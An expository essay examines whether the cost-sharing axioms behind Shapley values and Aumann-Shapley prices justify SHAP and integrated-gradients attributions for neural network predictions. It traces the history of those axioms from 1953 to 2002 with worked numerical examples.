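# Whether fairness axioms from cost allocation justify explanations of neural network predictions

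## The question, and the two problems it compares

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a neural network. The model takes an input with many features, such as the pixels of an image, the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), or the columns of a table. It returns a number, for instance a score for the label "fireboat" or for the decision to grant a loan. An attribution method then gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much the feature contributed to that output. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its recommendation.

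Two widely used kinds of attribution come from economics. One, which includes the SHAP family of methods, applies the Shapley value to a model's prediction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players achieves together. The other kind, integrated gradients, applies the Aumann-Shapley method, a later rule for dividing the cost of a shared service among its users. Defenders of each list a few axioms, conditions that any acceptable division should meet, such as giving equal shares to equal contributors and nothing to those who contribute nothing. They then cite a theorem that only one method meets all the axioms.

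When people split a bill, these axioms are demands of fairness. A pixel has no claim to fair treatment, which raises the question of whether axioms that justify a way of dividing costs also justify trusting an attribution as an explanation of a model. Some papers on attribution still use the language of fairness. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) presents Shapley's axioms as minimal requirements of fairness and consistency, and *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to the inputs of language models, introduces the rule that non-contributors receive nothing as a "minimal fairness condition".

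### Sharing a cost and dividing an output

In a cost-sharing problem, several players, such as people or departments, each demand some quantity of a service from one facility and receive a share of the cost. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, describe this with a cost function $F$. If the demands are $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, then $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all of them, and a method must assign each player a part of that cost.

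The attribution problem has the same shape, with features as the players. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each feature, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is a reference input to which the method compares the actual one, and for an image it could be a black image. They say they need a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause.

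| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Cost function | Model |
| Demand of a player | Value of a feature |
| Zero demand | Baseline |
| Cost share | Attribution |

Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the two problems match closely but not perfectly. In cost allocation, serving nobody costs nothing and the cost never falls when a demand rises, so no player should get a negative share. A model's output can fall when a feature rises, and neither its baseline nor its output at the baseline has to be zero, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Another difference, outside the mathematics, is that each demand comes from someone who wanted the service and has to pay for it. Economists adopted the axioms to charge these people acceptably.

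### The two formulas

To compute a Shapley value one needs a value function $v$, a rule that gives each subset $S$ of the players a worth $v(S)$. In cost sharing this can be the cost of serving only the players in $S$. For a model it has to be the output when only the features in $S$ are present, which is awkward, since most networks cannot run with some of their pixels missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a simple device that they name Baseline Shapley: the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. (There are other ways of making a feature absent, and they can give other attributions.) With the output at the baseline subtracted, so that the empty set is worth nothing, the value function is

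$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}) - f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the model and $N$ the set of all $n$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula gives the average change in worth when feature $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the features can join one at a time. The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the group $S$, and the fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$.

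Integrated gradients needs no value function, only a model whose output has a slope in each feature. Write $\partial_i f$ for the slope in feature $i$, and $p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(p(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

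The input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, with all features changing in proportion. At each point, the partial derivative measures how fast the output would change if only feature $i$ moved slightly. The integral averages these rates, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance feature $i$ covers. When the same formula is used to divide a bill, each player pays their marginal cost, accumulated as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

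The formulas are more closely related than they look. Both use paths through a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Baseline Shapley averages over all paths along the edges that switch one feature at a time, while integrated gradients uses the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi describe dividing each feature into many tiny steps and treating every step as a player. Random paths made of these steps concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley calculation on the steps approaches integrated gradients.

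### The four basic axioms

Four axioms recur in most of the justifications. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, state them for a value function $v$, with $\phi_i(v)$ as the share of player $i$:

- Completeness, which economists call efficiency or budget balance: the shares add up to the whole amount. $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$, which for Baseline Shapley is $f(x) - f(x')$.
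- Dummy: a player who never changes the result gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Symmetry: players with interchangeable roles get equal shares. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Additivity: the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each. $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. Many papers use linearity, which also allows scaling.

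Integrated gradients has no value function, so its versions of these axioms apply to the model itself. A feature is a dummy if the model's output never depends on it. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. Symmetric features must receive equal attributions if they have equal actual values and equal baseline values.

### An example with shares of 11 and 3

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 4x_1$ has two features. Its output is $6 + 8 = 14$ at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so there are 14 units to divide between the features.

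Baseline Shapley uses the output at the four corners of the box: $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(2,0) = 8$, $f(0,3) = 0$ and $f(2,3) = 14$. If feature 1 joins first, it adds 8, and feature 2 then adds 6. If feature 2 joins first, it adds nothing, and feature 1 then adds all 14. The averages are $(8 + 14)/2 = 11$ for feature 1 and $(6 + 0)/2 = 3$ for feature 2.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line of points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the model in $x_1$ is $x_2 + 4$, which is $3\alpha + 4$ along the line and averages 5.5. Feature 1 increases by 2, so its attribution is $2 \times 5.5 = 11$. The slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, which is $2\alpha$ along the line and averages 1. Feature 2 increases by 3, so its attribution is $3 \times 1 = 3$.

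Completeness holds because 11 and 3 sum to 14. The other axioms are easier to see if we split the model into its two terms. The term $4x_1$ is worth 8 at this input and does not involve feature 2, so dummy gives feature 2 nothing and completeness gives feature 1 all 8. The term $x_1x_2$ is worth 6, but it is worth nothing if either feature is zero. The two features are therefore interchangeable in its value function, and symmetry gives each of them 3. By additivity, feature 1 gets $8 + 3 = 11$ in total and feature 2 gets $0 + 3 = 3$.

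Anyone who accepts the four axioms for this value function must therefore arrive at 11 and 3. Shapley's uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarize, shows that the axioms determine the shares for any number of players. It breaks the value function into elementary games. In each one, a fixed group produces one unit if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Dummy, symmetry and completeness fix the shares in each elementary game, and linearity fixes them for any combination of these games.

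With integrated gradients, the symmetry axiom does not apply directly, because it requires the two features to have equal values and here they are 2 and 3. The symmetry step therefore also needs affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point. If feature 1 is measured in units of 2 and feature 2 in units of 3, both features equal 1 and the product term becomes 6 times their product. The symmetry axiom then applies, and each feature gets 3.

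The two formulas agree here because of this model's particular form. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that they agree for a function exactly when it is the sum of a multilinear function, in which no variable appears to a power above one, and functions of single variables. The example has this form, but neural networks in general do not. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple case of disagreement, the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which limits the result. The Shapley calculation assigns one half to each, because the output is zero while either feature is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. Both methods satisfy "symmetry", but in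 different senses. The version for value functions requires the equal split, while the version for models does not apply because the input values, 1 and 3, are different.

### Three claims that need separate support

An axiomatic defence of an attribution method usually rests on three claims: that only this method satisfies the axioms, that the axioms are reasonable requirements for an attribution, and that an attribution that satisfies them explains the prediction.

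Whether the axioms single out a method is a mathematical question that a proof or counterexample can settle, and the answer depends on the exact axioms and class of functions. Shapley's theorem about value functions is secure. For models, Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four basic axioms once features can vary continuously, so a uniqueness theorem (a proof that exactly one method satisfies a given list) needs further axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that one of the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients and its relatives was false as stated, because it relied on a theorem about costs that never fall, and they repaired it with an extra axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, that several different lists of axioms single out integrated gradients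 within suitable classes of methods.

Most of the dispute is about whether the axioms are reasonable and whether satisfying them explains anything, and no theorem can settle those questions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, observe that for any two of symmetry, dummy and additivity, some division other than the Shapley value satisfies those two and violates the third. Uniqueness is therefore a reason to use the Shapley value only for someone who already accepts all the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi give reasons for accepting them that are not about fairness. They say that an attribution forces a linear form on the model, so it ought to preserve whatever linear structure the model already has. They regard completeness as part of how one frames the problem.

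Others find these demands less obvious. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that importance may well not be additive when features interact, and that it is unclear why axioms for a feature's importance should refer to every possible submodel. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity as reasonable and rejects completeness as intuitive but "overly restrictive".

Even if every axiom is reasonable, an attribution still needs explanatory warrant, a reason to think that its user can learn something true and relevant from it about why the model gave its output. Some defenders think this follows more or less directly. Sundararajan and Najmi write that attributions show how influential a feature was in a loan decision and "thus have explanatory value". Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for models, went further in 2010, claiming that the axioms ensure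 that any effect of the features on the output will show up in the Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes and disputes this claim. If it were right, one would expect a feature's importance to correspond to the size of its Shapley value, and the paper argues that it does not.

In the example, the attribution is calculated correctly but may still not be what a user needs. Suppose a user wants to know how much the output would drop if one feature went back to its baseline. The drop is 14 for feature 1, from 14 to 0, and 6 for feature 2, from 14 to 8. Neither number appears in the attribution of 11 and 3, and no attribution that satisfies completeness could contain both, because they add up to 20 and the attributions must total 14. As a bill for two departments, 11 and 3 might be sensible, because a bill has to cover the full total, including the 6 units that arise only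 when both are served. A user of the model doesn't need numbers that add up to the total, and may simply want the 14 and the 6.

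## What the axioms were for: dividing real costs, 1953 to 2002

Shapley's 1953 paper was about what a player could expect to get out of a game in which groups can form and divide what they win, not about dividing bills. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* describes his axioms as a definition of the "expected pay-off" in such a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. On this reading, the axioms need little appeal to fairness. Symmetry holds because a player's prospects depend on their role in the game and not on their name. Dummy holds because someone who adds nothing to any group has nothing to bargain with. Completeness assumes that all the players will cooperate and leave nothing undivided, and additivity assumes that a player's prospects in two games together are the sum of their prospects in each.

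When the formula is used to divide a bill, the axioms need different justifications, because a share is now what a person has to pay rather than what they can expect to win. Economists supplied these justifications over the following decades, mainly for the Aumann-Shapley method.

### From games to telephone rates

Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the value to games with so many players that no single player makes a noticeable difference. They called these games non-atomic, and presented the axiomatic part of the theory in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), before their 1974 book. When so many players join in random order, the mix of players who have joined stays almost constant, so the Aumann-Shapley method follows a straight line. A given player is equally likely to join at any stage, so the method gives every stage on the line the same weight.

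Cornell University was the first to use this theory for a real bill. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) sought "fair" rates that would cover all the costs of services that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. They modelled the problem as a non-atomic game and used its value as the rates. Cornell adopted the method for its internal telephone billing, as Samet and Tauman (1982) report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

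Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain the construction with a heap of corn. A producer piles several types of corn together, and every tiny portion of the heap counts as a player. The worth of any part of the heap is the cost of producing it. The value of the game assigns each portion its contribution to the total cost, and the price of a type of corn is the value of one unit of it.

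The players in this game are bits of corn, which have no more claim to fair treatment than pixels do. Only the buyers have such a claim, and they enter later, when they pay for the units they take. So economists were already applying the axioms to things rather than people, though somebody had to pay for those things.

### A bill of 210

Suppose that two departments share a service. Providing $Q$ units of it costs

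$$C(Q) = 10Q - 0.1Q^2,$$

so the first unit costs about 10 and each further unit a little less (up to $Q = 50$, where the formula stops making sense as a cost). The small department demands 10 units and the large one 20. The bill is $300 - 90 = 210$.

One obvious price is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, which is $10 - 0.2Q$, or 4 when $Q = 30$. Berg's text on public utilities, *Cost Allocations and Game Theory* (1984), gives the standard argument that this price leads to the best level of output, because users then order another unit only if it is worth at least what it costs to provide. But a price of 4 on 30 units brings in 120, which leaves 90 unpaid. Berg notes that deciding who should carry the overhead costs is a hard problem for regulators, and efficiency alone does not settle it.

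The Aumann-Shapley price averages the marginal cost over the whole way up. When both departments have received a fraction $t$ of their demands, the total is $30t$ and the marginal cost is $10 - 6t$. The price is

$$p = \int_0^1 (10 - 6t)\,dt = 7,$$

and the departments pay 70 and 140, which add up to 210. In this case the calculation was hardly necessary, because 7 is also the average cost, 210 divided by 30. The method is more useful when the users demand different things, such as daytime calls and night-time calls, which affect the cost differently and have no common unit to average over.

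### The reason for each axiom

In 1982 two pairs of economists independently derived the Aumann-Shapley prices from axioms about prices alone. Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, showed that exactly one procedure has four properties they considered desirable. Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, stressed that their axioms involve only cost functions and quantities, "not any notion of game theory". A university treasurer could therefore judge the axioms without a view on bargaining or coalitions. Samet and Tauman restated the axioms the same year and gave an economic reason for most of them.

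Completeness, which this literature calls cost sharing, requires total revenue to equal total cost. The requirement was there because the organisation needed prices that covered its telephone bill. Nobody in this literature argued that the true contributions of the calls must sum to that bill. Samet and colleagues say that their analysis suits a public monopoly that a regulator allows neither to make a profit nor to run a loss, and may be irrelevant elsewhere. With many small producers and consumers, competition would set the prices, and these would generally differ from the Aumann-Shapley prices.

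The dummy axiom protects people from paying for costs they did nothing to cause. Lemaire explains in *An Application of Game Theory* that insurance companies judge managers partly by the profit of their class of insurance, so managers would be unhappy to learn that an unfair allocation of costs made their class subsidise another. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (1983) likewise cites as an advantage of Aumann-Shapley prices that they avoid the cross-subsidies between goods that would be needed if prices also took account of demand.

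The dummy axiom by itself covers only the extreme case of a user who never affects the cost. Most suspected subsidies are harder to detect, as an example from Samet and colleagues shows. Two depots hold 20 loads each, and two destinations need 20 loads each. A load from the first depot costs 10 to send to destination 1 and 15 to send to destination 2. From the second depot, the costs are 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies destination 1 from the second depot, for 20,000, and destination 2 from the first, for 300. If each destination paid for its own deliveries, destination 1 would pay almost everything, although it is cheaper to reach from either depot. It gets the expensive loads only because sending them to destination 2 would cost even more.

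The Aumann-Shapley prices correct this. For the first half of the rise from zero to full demand, the cheap depot can serve everyone, and the marginal costs are 10 and 15. After that, one more load for destination 1 has to come from the expensive depot and costs 1,000. One more load for destination 2 costs 1,005, because it comes from the cheap depot for 15 but pushes one of destination 1's loads to the expensive depot, which adds 990. The averages are 505 and 510 per load, and 20 loads at each price bring in exactly the total cost of 20,300. Charging the final marginal costs of 1,000 and 1,005 would collect 40,100 and leave a profit of 19,800.

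Symmetry became a rule about goods, which Samet and Tauman call consistency. They argue that if a firm makes red and blue cars that cost the same to produce, the two should have the same price, because in terms of cost they are the same commodity. Together with completeness, consistency gives proportionality, which means that when cost depends only on the total number of units, a user who takes twice as many units pays twice as much. Proportionality is stronger than symmetry between users, which would require two departments with equal demands to pay equal amounts but would not determine how to charge departments with demands of 10 and 20.

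Samet and Tauman explain additivity with a cost that consists of labour and raw materials. The price of each good must be the sum of a price for the labour and a price for the materials. Without additivity, a department's bill could change when the accountant merged two ledgers, even though nobody had used or spent anything different, and departments would have a reason to argue about bookkeeping.

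The last two axioms are rescaling and positivity. Rescaling requires the price of a tonne to be a thousand times the price of a kilogram. Positivity requires prices to be zero or higher if producing more never lowers the cost.

### How the axioms determine the price

Samet and Tauman's proof shows what each axiom contributes. It begins with a single good. Additivity and positivity together imply that the good's price is a weighted sum of the marginal costs from zero to the quantity produced. Rescaling ensures that the same weights apply whatever the quantity produced.

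To get from one good to many, they consider costs that depend only on a weighted total of the goods, such as $(2x_1 + 3x_2)^4$. Here a unit of good 1 counts as two standard units and a unit of good 2 as three. Rescaling converts the goods into standard units, and consistency gives all standard units the same price. Every polynomial is a combination of functions of this kind, so additivity extends the result to all polynomials, and these approximate any smooth cost function closely enough to determine its prices. If $F$ is the cost function and $a$ the list of quantities, the price of good $i$ must have the form

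$$P_i(F, a) = \int_0^1 \partial_i F(ta)\,d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ gives the weight of each stage $t$ on the way up. The dummy axiom does not appear in the list because it follows from this formula: a good that never affects the cost has a marginal cost of zero at every stage.

Infinitely many pricing rules still satisfy the conditions used so far. Putting all the weight on the last stage sets the price in the example at the marginal cost of 4. With all the weight on the first stage, the price is 10, and the departments pay 300 for a service that costs 210. Putting it all on the halfway point gives a price of 7, which recovers the total cost here but would not for most other cost functions. Only equal weights make revenue match cost for every cost function, so adding completeness leaves only the Aumann-Shapley price.

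Samet and Tauman also drop completeness and replace the positivity axiom with a stricter one, which forbids negative prices whenever cost is non-decreasing near the quantities actually produced, even if it decreases at smaller quantities. The only rules that then satisfy the axioms charge marginal cost or a fixed multiple of it. Adding the natural requirement that a good costing 1 per unit has a price of 1 leaves only marginal cost pricing.

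Marginal-cost prices and Aumann-Shapley prices therefore both satisfy additivity, consistency and rescaling. The choice between them depends on whether prices must cover the total cost or should reflect only costs near the current level of output. The economists needed to cover the total cost, so they chose Aumann-Shapley prices, which average marginal cost over the whole path from zero to current output. For a neural network, the corresponding choice is between the model's slope at the input and integrated gradients.

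### Disputes about additivity and group charges

The axioms had critics within game theory almost from the beginning. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to additivity in particular. They pointed out that adding two games together creates a new game with its own structure, which the players need not treat as two separate games. The new game may lead to quite different outcomes, so there is no reason to expect its value to equal the sum of the two separate values. They considered this a flaw in the concept but had no alternative to suggest.

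This is a serious objection to the value as a forecast of what players will get. It has less force against a rule for setting prices, because Samet and Tauman derive additivity for prices from two simpler demands. The first is that the price of a bundle should be the sum of the prices of the goods in it. The second is that when a firm produces goods independently, such as cars and shoes, the cost of making one should not affect the price of the other. Suppose each car is a bundle of two imaginary goods, one causing only the labour costs and the other only the material costs. The two goods must be priced separately under the second demand, and the price of the car must be the sum of their prices under the first, which gives additivity. Anyone who rejects additivity for prices must therefore reject one of these demands, and neither looks unreasonable for an ordinary price list.

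Luce and Raiffa's worry applies again, however, when the users can leave. A group considering its own arrangements compares its total bill with what it would pay alone, regardless of how the accountant has divided the total. In economics, the core is the set of divisions in which no group pays more than it would alone. The shares of 70 and 140 are in the core, since the small department alone would pay $C(10) = 90$ and the large one $C(20) = 160$. An equal split of 105 each is not, because the small department would pay less by leaving.

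With three users, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Suppose that a telephone line costs 6 and can serve one department or two neighbouring ones. Central is next to both North and South, which are too far apart to share a line, so serving all three takes two lines and costs 12. Savings are possible only if Central takes part. Averaging the cost Central adds over the six orders of joining gives it a share of 2, while North and South pay 5 each. North and Central then pay 7 between them, although they could share a line on their own for 6. The only division in the core charges North and South 6 each and Central nothing.

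It is not obvious which answer is better. A division in the core gives no group a reason to leave, but here it lets Central use the service for free, because either neighbour would gladly take Central in on those terms. The example does show that a rule can satisfy all four basic axioms and still fail a test that the people paying may consider more important. Since only the Shapley value satisfies those four axioms, any rule that always chooses a division in the core when one exists must break one of them. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, is such a rule. It treats the worst-treated group as well as possible, and it violates additivity.

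### Three additive rules and Moulin's remark

Even economists who accepted additivity and dummy had several rules to choose from. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, took these two axioms as given and considered four others. Scale invariance is the rescaling axiom under another name. Demand monotonicity requires that a user who demands more not pay less. The other two apply when everybody demands the same good: one places a cap on each user's share, and the other requires everyone to pay the average cost per unit. Different pairs of these axioms lead to different rules:

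- Scale invariance and average-cost pricing lead to the Aumann-Shapley method.
- Demand monotonicity and the cap lead to serial cost sharing, under which all users share costs equally until the smallest demand has been met, then the remaining users share further costs equally, and so on.
- Scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to the random-order rules, which charge each user the cost they add on joining, averaged over some distribution of orders. The Shapley value is the one that gives all orders the same probability.

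*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin 2002), a chapter of the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, explains how such rules are related. Each additive rule corresponds to a rationing method, a way of dividing a limited supply among people with different claims. If a producer makes a single good one unit at a time, the rationing method determines who receives each unit, and that person pays its marginal cost. The table applies this to the bill of 210 and to a congested service that costs $Q^3$, with demands of 1 and 2 and a bill of 27.

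| Rule | Who receives the next unit | Shares of 210 | Shares of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Both users, in proportion to their demands | 70 and 140 | 9 and 18 |
| Serial cost sharing | Both equally, until the smaller demand is met | 80 and 130 | 4 and 23 |
| Shapley value | One user until fully served, then the other, in random order | 70 and 140 | 10 and 17 |

The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley shares coincide for the first bill because its cost function is quadratic, and Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two formulas agree for such functions. They differ for the second bill, where the Shapley value breaks proportionality by charging the small user 10 for one unit and the large user 8.5 for each of two identical units. Serial cost sharing also breaks proportionality, but by design. It charges the small user only 4, because the high costs of the congested service come mostly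 from units that only the large user ordered. Someone who wants to protect light users from heavy use by others may find this fairer than a uniform price.

All three rules in the table are additive, yet they reflect three different ideas of what the small user owes. This helps explain a remark in Moulin's survey. He presents the subject as the equitable division of joint costs, but observes that its main axioms are structural invariances, not driven by equity or incentives. These axioms require the answer to stay the same, or change in a matching way, when someone describes or arranges the same problem differently, such as by changing kilograms to tonnes or splitting a cost into two ledgers. They keep the calculation stable without determining who deserves what.

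Defenders of attribution have taken up the remark because it suggests that the axioms might apply to pixels as well as people. But it does not cover every axiom in this history. Completeness came from the need to pay a bill, proportionality from the idea that identical units should have the same price, and demand monotonicity from concern about how users would behave. Moulin also considered additivity open to question. He ends the abstract of the survey by calling the study of non-additive methods a promising direction for research.

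### Whether users accept a rule, and what it makes them do

People who receive a bill can object to it, make other arrangements or change what they order, so economists can test a rule without relying on the appeal of its axioms. Cornell's adoption of the telephone rates is some evidence that an organisation could accept them, but it does not show that the users found them fair or would have rejected another rule. The core is a stricter test of acceptance, because it identifies the groups that would gain by leaving.

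A bad rule can also lead to bad decisions. The worst error Lemaire describes is under-pricing. If an insurer allocates too little of its operating costs to a type of policy, it may sell that policy below the break-even price without knowing it until the losses appear.

In the two-department example, a price of 7 covers the bill but discourages some useful orders. A user who values one more unit at 6 will not order it at that price, although it would add only about 4 to the total cost. Economists therefore had to weigh the benefit of covering the bill against this loss. In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, Moulin and Shenker (1996) compared methods that cover costs exactly with methods that serve the efficient set of users, requiring that nobody gain by misreporting what access is worth to them. They treated completeness as one aim among others and examined what could be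 gained by giving it up.

Mirman and Tauman considered how users respond to prices. An administrator calculates Aumann-Shapley prices for a given list of quantities, but users who see those prices may want other quantities, for which the prices would be wrong. They proved that, for a general class of cost functions, there are Aumann-Shapley prices at which users want to buy exactly the quantities used to calculate them.

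The Aumann-Shapley method can violate demand monotonicity. Suppose a workshop assembles pairs from one part ordered by Anna and one ordered by Ben, and its only cost is 1 per pair. The total cost is then the smaller of the two orders. If Anna orders 10 parts and Ben orders 9, the cost is 9, and the Aumann-Shapley method charges all of it to Ben because his order limits the number of pairs. If Ben orders 30 instead, the cost rises to 10, but Anna pays all of it and Ben's bill falls from 9 to 0. Under the Shapley value, his bill would rise from 4.5 to 5.

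Sundararajan and colleagues found the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective for this same cost function, the minimum of two numbers. In cost sharing, the equal split is preferable for a practical reason, which is that the other rule rewards Ben for ordering parts he does not need. This reason does not apply when explaining an image classifier, because a pixel does not choose its brightness to lower its attribution.

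## How the axioms were carried over to models, 2010 to 2017

Before researchers used cost-sharing formulas to explain neural networks, they used them to divide changes in ordinary business figures. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan posed the attribution problem for a function $f$ of several variables, whose initial values are listed in $r$ and final values in $s$. The problem is to determine how much of the change $f(s) - f(r)$ is due to each variable. Cost sharing is the special case in which every variable starts at zero and the function never decreases when a variable increases.

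Their first example is a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is $e = a \cdot p \cdot c$, where $a$ is the amount it buys, $p$ the price in the foreign currency and $c$ the exchange rate. The manufacturing department influences $a$ by using the good more or less efficiently, the procurement department negotiates $p$, and nobody in the firm controls $c$. An attribution of a rise in spending could then apportion blame between the two departments or determine their bonuses. With the numbers that Sun and Sundararajan use, spending rises from 4 to 90:

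| Variable | Change | Slope at the final values, times the change | Aumann-Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 to 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 1 to 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 to 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | | 130.5 | 86 |

Attributions based on the slopes at the final values add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The Aumann-Shapley method averages the slopes over the whole change, so its attributions add up to 86. If bonuses depend on these numbers, the departments can legitimately object to the first set, because they would be blamed for an increase that never happened. An exchange rate can't be treated unfairly. It gets a share so that the departments aren't held responsible for changes in the currency.

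### New reasons for the old axioms

Since some of the variables no longer represented people, the axioms needed reasons that did not depend on anyone's claims. Sun and Sundararajan give two for additivity. The first is that if a system consists of independent processes whose results are added together, it should be possible to analyse each process separately. The second, which Sundararajan and Najmi later repeated, is that an attribution should preserve any linear structure in the function. The first reason resembles the argument about labour and materials in a price list, but neither reason depends on anyone paying.

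They justify dummy only by saying that a variable irrelevant to the outcome should be ignored. They justify completeness by saying that an attribution should account for the whole change, and that it is hard to interpret in practice if it leaves a gap like the one in the table. The case for affine scale invariance is stronger than it was in cost sharing. The variables may measure different things, and some, such as temperature, have no natural zero, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not change the result.

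Their version of symmetry is anonymity, which requires that relabelling the variables leave the attributions unchanged. They explain it in terms of fairness, as treating all variables equally apart from their initial and final values. A simpler reason, which doesn't depend on fairness, is that the function gives the same output whatever its variables are called, so an attribution that depended on the names would reflect something outside the function.

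Sun and Sundararajan list two differences between attribution and cost sharing. Attributions can be negative, as Lundstrom and colleagues also noted, and they concern a change from one set of values to another, while cost shares concern a single set of demands.

A change between two sets of values can't be attributed correctly by calculating cost shares for each set, starting from zero, and subtracting the initial shares from the final ones. Suppose an advertiser gets 10 clicks in each of two weeks while the price per click rises from 1 to 3. Spending rises from 10 to 30, entirely because of the price. The subtraction method divides the 30 equally between clicks and price, does the same with the 10, and subtracts 5 from 15, so it attributes half of the increase to the number of clicks, which did not change. Sun and Sundararajan explain that this method describes a change from the initial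 values down to zero and then up to the final values. They conclude that "naively applying the cost sharing framework may not be appropriate in this case", but they had no general objection to borrowing from economics.

### Conditions that a neural network does not meet

Sun and Sundararajan require the function to be known, deterministic and multilinear, and the initial and final values to be exact. They specify that the function is "not learned from data", and contrast their problem with regression, where the function is an estimate. Besides the firm's spending, their examples include the return on a portfolio and the points scored by a basketball team. In these cases the function is true by definition or describes a system that somebody built and understands.

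"Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions" requires a multilinear function because uniqueness can be proved there. Its axioms leave only one method for functions on which the Aumann-Shapley method and the Shapley calculation agree. For all other functions, both methods satisfy the axioms but give different answers. The paper also objects to the usual kind of uniqueness theorem, which assumes that a method must satisfy the axioms for every possible cost function. An analyst normally has one function to explain, and several methods may satisfy the axioms for that function. The same objection applies to explaining a single trained network.

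A trained network is known in that anyone with its weights can calculate its output, and it is usually deterministic. But it is learned from data and is not multilinear. The two sets of values being compared also need not both have occurred. The firm really did spend 4 in one quarter and 90 in the next, so there was a change to explain. A photograph usually did not start as a black image, and the difference between the two outputs exists only because somebody chose to compare them.

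Even when all the conditions hold, the result depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Sun and Sundararajan illustrate this with an advertiser who pays for search ads and for cheaper ads on other websites:

| | Cost per click | Clicks | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads | $1 to $2 | 100 to 100 | $100 to $200 |
| Website ads | $0.01 to $0.02 | 100 to 10,000 | $1 to $200 |
| Together | $0.505 to $0.0396 | 200 to 10,100 | $101 to $400 |

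The prices of both kinds of ad doubled, but the average price fell because most of the new clicks were on the cheaper kind. If the variables are the average price and the total number of clicks, the method attributes a decrease of about $2,397 to price. If the two kinds of ad are treated separately, the amounts attributed to their prices add up to an increase of $150.50. Both calculations satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which to use. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the second as more meaningful. Someone explaining an image classifier must similarly choose whether to treat single pixels or larger regions as the features.

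### The Shapley value as a measure of influence

Machine learning researchers had already begun applying the Shapley value to learned models. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their opening example is a passenger on the Titanic. A simple model gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raised her predicted chance, while travelling third class and being an adult lowered it.

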